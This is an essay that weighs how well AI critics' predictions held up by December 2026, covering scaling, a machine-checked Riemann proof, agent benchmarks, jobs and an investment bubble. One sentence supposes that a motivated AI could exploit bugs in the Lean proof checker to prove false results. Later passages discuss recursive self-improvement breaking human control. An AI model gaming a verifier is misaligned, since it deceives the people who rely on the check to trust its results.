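That essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), appeared eight months before ChatGPT. Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains neural networks with many layers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that language models predicted text better as engineers added data and computing power. Marcus replied that predicting words isn't comprehension, and that these "scaling laws" were only observations, which could stop holding. He thought the field might "already be running into scaling limits". His evidence included tests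 of models larger than GPT-3, in which extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong as a forecast about ability. A year later, GPT-4 solved the everyday puzzles that Marcus had used against GPT-3, and by 2025 a language model was solving olympiad problems. Marcus had hedged with "may" and "perhaps", but most people remember the unhedged title.

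Marcus stands by his 2022 essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That claim is narrower than the essay's argument, and it is still an open question. It is also hard to test, because laboratories didn't rely on scaling alone. They added reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check and gave the models tools, so nobody knows how far scaling the 2022 methods alone would have gone.

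The essay's advice has held up better than its title. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to codes. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, such a program computes that x is 14 even if those numbers are new to it. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for each game, in which a rule-based program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. He also argued that symbols suit formal verification, in which software checks that a result is correct.

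Current agents do much of this. They write code, run it and read the result, and the code is symbol manipulation in exactly his sense. He can fairly call that a hybrid, though the neural network also writes the symbols, and he had described arithmetic as a domain where networks alone still struggled.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, about one number in 14 near a million would be prime. The hypothesis states that these probabilities predict the true count of primes up to n with an error of roughly √n.

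Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers then spent a day trying to find something wrong with it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof.
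3. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. Several independent programs checked the raw proof and accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

The last check matters because, as Aaronson recalls, bugs in Lean once let people prove that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Rubinstein ran further checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the proof is correct.

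Aaronson meant his title as a joke about the critics. So many readers took it for an insult to language models that he added a note explaining the joke.

Proofs that no computer has checked have done less well. Aaronson observed that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. That is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed within a day. According to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check.

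Critics and forecasters both misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. Just before the announcement, the site's forecast was for a solution in about 2035. In July it had been for the 2040s. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of the hypothesis being solved within 40 days at 0.05%.

Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. So far he is right, though programming has also gained a great deal. Jarred Sumner reported in July 2026 that he had moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days by supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support,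 and he estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Rewrites suit agents because software can test each piece of the new program against the old one. An agent designing a new product has no existing program to show whether its design is good.

### "Just by chance"

In a talk at Harvey Mudd College on 12 November 2024, Bender said that correct output is correct "just by chance". According to The Student Life, she then said, "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball, right?", referring to a toy that gives random answers to questions. She also dismissed retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

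If she meant this as a claim about reliability, it was already wrong. Twenty months earlier, GPT-4 had answered about three-quarters of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would get about a quarter right. If she meant only that nothing in the system aims at the truth, the toy is a bad comparison.

The Riemann proof shows how much difference checking makes. Rubinstein counted 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend, including human-written material from Mathlib. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked any of them, the chance that all were right would be 0.9999^1,484,729, or about 1 in 10⁶⁴. A long chain of mostly reliable steps therefore can't be trusted unless something catches the errors, as Lean does. Bender's warning has more force for a long report on a company's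 prospects, which has no comparable check.

In the same talk she asked whether any other field judges present technology by "an imagined future". Her complaint holds up even though some of what was imagined has since happened, because a school that paid for a tutoring chatbot in 2024 got one with that year's abilities.

### Claims in *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna accept that some machine learning works well, such as spell-checkers and software that marks the parts of an X-ray a radiologist should examine closely. They wrote the book in late 2024 and described as hype the idea that AI is "on the verge of doing science for us" and will cure cancer and solve global warming.

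The claim still holds for cancer and the climate, but as a general statement about science it held up for less than two years. In May 2026 an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances, and by November language models had designed proteins that bind to their targets.

They also joked that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner", citing crashes involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" mode. The criticism of Tesla was fair, because that mode still needed an attentive driver. But when they were writing, Waymo was already selling rides in Phoenix and San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel.

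Critics did better when they looked at a particular product. Olson was right about Google's edited Gemini video, and Brown was right that Devin had not done the job in its Upwork demonstration. In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, after three days because scientists kept posting references it had invented. In 2023 a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was embarrassed after citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

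A 2022 warning about invented citations was still useful three years later. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court cases that involve them, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. The total depends on how many lawyers use AI tools as well as how often the tools go wrong, so it isn't an error rate.

### Where the best systems fall short

The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, measures how often people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The claim that agents fail at almost all freelance work was correct in 2025 but no longer held by November 2026, although even the best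 agent still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

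Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, but thinks they still need "considerable supervision" (*YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi, 2026). When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake and then reads the argument himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as a vote, because their errors aren't independent.

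These results support much of the critics' practical advice. People who use an agent for work that software can't check need to know enough to check it themselves, and they need to count the time spent checking when they judge whether the agent is worth using. The results don't support the stronger claim that the output is worthless.

### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Riemann result came from mathematicians who accepted, or soon had to accept, that it was correct.

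The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research free from dependence on AI companies, responded on the day of the announcement with its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It argued that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct". The second claim held up for only about a day, unless "full certainty" means a stricter standard than mathematicians apply to other proofs.

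The first criticism had more merit. Alpöge knew the proof's route, which descends from an older argument about a simpler related problem, but nobody had read all 17 million lines. The proof is quickly becoming easier to follow. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality, and that inequality to thirteen assumptions that he still has to write out in full, so it doesn't yet prove everything. On 25 November a version of the Lean proof appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

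De Toffoli and Duede raise a deeper objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof gives each reader reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because a mathematician can in principle go through it alone, grasp the ideas and pass them on. If only a computer can get through a formal proof, people have to trust the computer. De Toffoli and Duede expect the flood of such proofs to make mathematicians rethink what they want from a proof.

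This is partly a dispute over a definition. By the critics' account, the hypothesis is now known to be true but not yet proved, which is odd, though no odder than denying that anything has changed. Their complaint also weakens as people read and simplify the argument, and it would be much stronger if nobody ever managed to do so.

In 1979 Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, with Alan Perlis, argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticising it and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution. They are right that human attention is scarce and that a flood of dense papers makes it harder to find the ones worth reading. But their subtitle also calls automated proof-solving "the Same Old Dead End", and the paper is dated 18 November 2026,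 two days before the Riemann proof.

The objection that held up best came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In a declaration of 11 September, the medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems, so the later Riemann proof did not refute them. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week.

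Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted on the same site that their objections "will not age well". He pointed out that people produced the classification of finite simple groups without AI, and it runs to thousands of pages that no one mathematician can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks many such protests confuse fear for jobs, which he shares, with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, which doesn't require leaving problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Understanding might even get easier if the answers come first, but it is too early to know.

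### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor turned from products to the longer term in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. They rejected the view of AI as something like a separate species, whether it saves people or destroys them.

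In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument that a better model changes society only after a long process in which someone builds a product, organisations adopt it, and people rearrange their work and rules around it. On this view, benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, so governments and employers have many chances to step in, and much of what limits AI lies outside the system. The usual comparison is with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big motor, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the buildings.

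They think the technology is easier to predict than its effects. As evidence, they cite a forecast of the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the scenario "AI 2027", wrote in 2021. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate, while his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One forecaster is a small sample. If they are right that effects are harder to predict, their own confidence about gradual change also deserves some caution.

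Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't depend on AI being weak, and Narayanan says that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. Even if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a hospital could still take five years to change how it books appointments. The thesis therefore held up better in 2026 than Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

Their position on self-improving AI has changed. In September 2025 they wrote that their argument held even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception makes the thesis harder to refute,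 because a defender can now attribute any very rapid change to it, but unlike many forecasters, Narayanan stated his exception before he needed it.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence bearing on the exception. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, "with substantial uncertainty". At double speed, a year would bring twelve extra months of progress, and AI's help would account for nearly ten of them.

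Salvaggio is suspicious of the assessment, which Anthropic commissioned and which came out two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate. METR's staff did see the evidence, so their figure is more credible than the company's word but less so than a published study.

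In a 2026 note about one of Anthropic's charts, Narayanan had already explained why faster research needn't mean an explosion. He writes that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that neither amounts to automating a whole process or to faster progress. His precedent is software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and what users get hasn't clearly improved. People still do the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He does think a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could break human control, and he would rather regulators watched for that than for a certain amount of computing power.

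METR's estimate partly conflicts with his argument. In his chain, faster progress comes well after the automation of tasks, but METR found signs of faster progress at a company where people still run the research. The estimate concerns scores on well-specified tasks, though, where he would expect AI to do best.

Some critics dislike the thesis for the opposite reason. In a talk to educators on 23 November 2026, which she published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) treats the word "normal" as rhetoric that people can reject. The worry is understandable, because a headteacher who hears that AI is like electricity may conclude that the school can only choose how to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives the school more say than that, since they think most of the power over AI's effects lies in deployment. They have admitted that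 the word invites misreading and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters's objection is about who gets to decide that a technology is here to stay. It is hard to test and isn't a forecast.

### Programmers and jobs

In July 2025 METR published the experiment that critics cite most often. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

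The result was good evidence about expert programmers in early 2025 and excellent evidence that people misjudge their own speed. The finding about programmers' speed soon went out of date. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Some programmers wouldn't work without AI or held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, so the true gain was probably larger than the trial could show.

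In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain, and the Planet*, Bender and Hanna forecast that AI wouldn't take people's jobs but would make those jobs "a lot worse". They expected employers to cut pay and staff even though the tools do the work badly, then rehire people cheaply to fix the results. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to avoid being paid a lower rewriting rate for fixing a chatbot's script.

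The first half has mostly held up for people who already have jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found in 2025 that two years of use had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The results for beginners are worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had cut hiring. It also found that hiring of young people fell in jobs with little exposure, so something other than AI may explain part of the American gap.

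Nobody has tested the second half, that AI makes jobs worse, nearly as well. It is easy to find workers whose jobs AI has made worse, and others who are glad to be rid of dull tasks. Narayanan mentions burnout among programmers, but declines in job quality are harder to measure than job losses.

### The bubble

By October 2025 warnings of an AI bubble were common. The netwars review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) names the writers Cory Doctorow and Ed Zitron, the *Daily Telegraph*, *The Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal* among those issuing such warnings. In late 2024 Bender and Hanna thought they were writing from inside "the height of the AI hype bubble", citing the $27.1 billion that venture capitalists had put into AI and machine learning companies in three months. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about three times as much in one day, so if there is a bubble, 2024 was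 far from its height.

Anthropic's share price has since been a poor guide to whether the critics were right. The company sold its shares at $83, and they rose 17% on the first day. *Fortune* reported that they were below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they stood at about $120. Marcus maintains that AI isn't profitable enough to justify what companies are spending, and that the Riemann proof doesn't help a business that wants a correct tax return.

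A prediction that prices will fall at some unstated time can't be proved wrong. Anyone who gave such a warning in 2025 could claim success if prices crashed in 2029, even though an investor who sold in 2025 would have missed any gains in between. A crash also wouldn't show that the technology was useless. Railways remained useful after investors lost money on railway shares in the 1840s. The netwars review credits Bender and Hanna with a better argument, that the money could have gone to something more valuable, which can be true even if share prices never fall.

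### The record so far

The table sorts the main claims by type. A "conceptual" claim depends on how a word such as "meaning" or "proof" should be defined.

| Claim | Date | Type | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone can't teach a model meaning (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Conceptual | Still disputed. Developers no longer train leading models on text prediction alone |
| Deep learning may be hitting scaling limits (Marcus) | March 2022 | Ability | Wrong |
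| Neural networks work best with symbolic tools (Marcus) | March 2022 | Ability | Largely right |
| Google's Gemini video misrepresented the product (Olson) | December 2023 | Product | Right, though the ability arrived about a year later |
| AI that predicts individuals' behaviour "will likely never work" (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 2024 | Ability | Too confident, but many products remain weak |
| Verification will help mathematics more than other fields (Marcus) | 2024 | Ability | Right so far, with programming close behind |
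| Correct output is correct "just by chance" (Bender) | November 2024 | Ability | Wrong about reliability |
| AI "on the verge of doing science" is hype (Bender and Hanna) | 2025 | Ability | Wrong for mathematics, right for cancer and the climate |
| AI won't take your job but will make it worse (Bender and Hanna) | 2025 | Economic | First half mostly right, doubtful for beginners. Second half untested |
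| AI will change society gradually (Narayanan and Kapoor) | April 2025 | Economic | Holding up, with an exception for self-improving AI since July 2026 |
| AI is a financial bubble (Zitron, Doctorow and others) | By October 2025 | Economic | Unresolved |
| Solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding (Tao and fellow medallists) | September 2026 | Conceptual | Unaffected by the Riemann proof |
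| Automated proof-solving is a dead end (DeMillo and Lipton) | November 2026 | Ability | Wrong about finding proofs, open about understanding them |
| No mathematician can be fully certain the Riemann proof is correct (Association for Human Mathematics) | November 2026 | Ability | Overtaken within a day |
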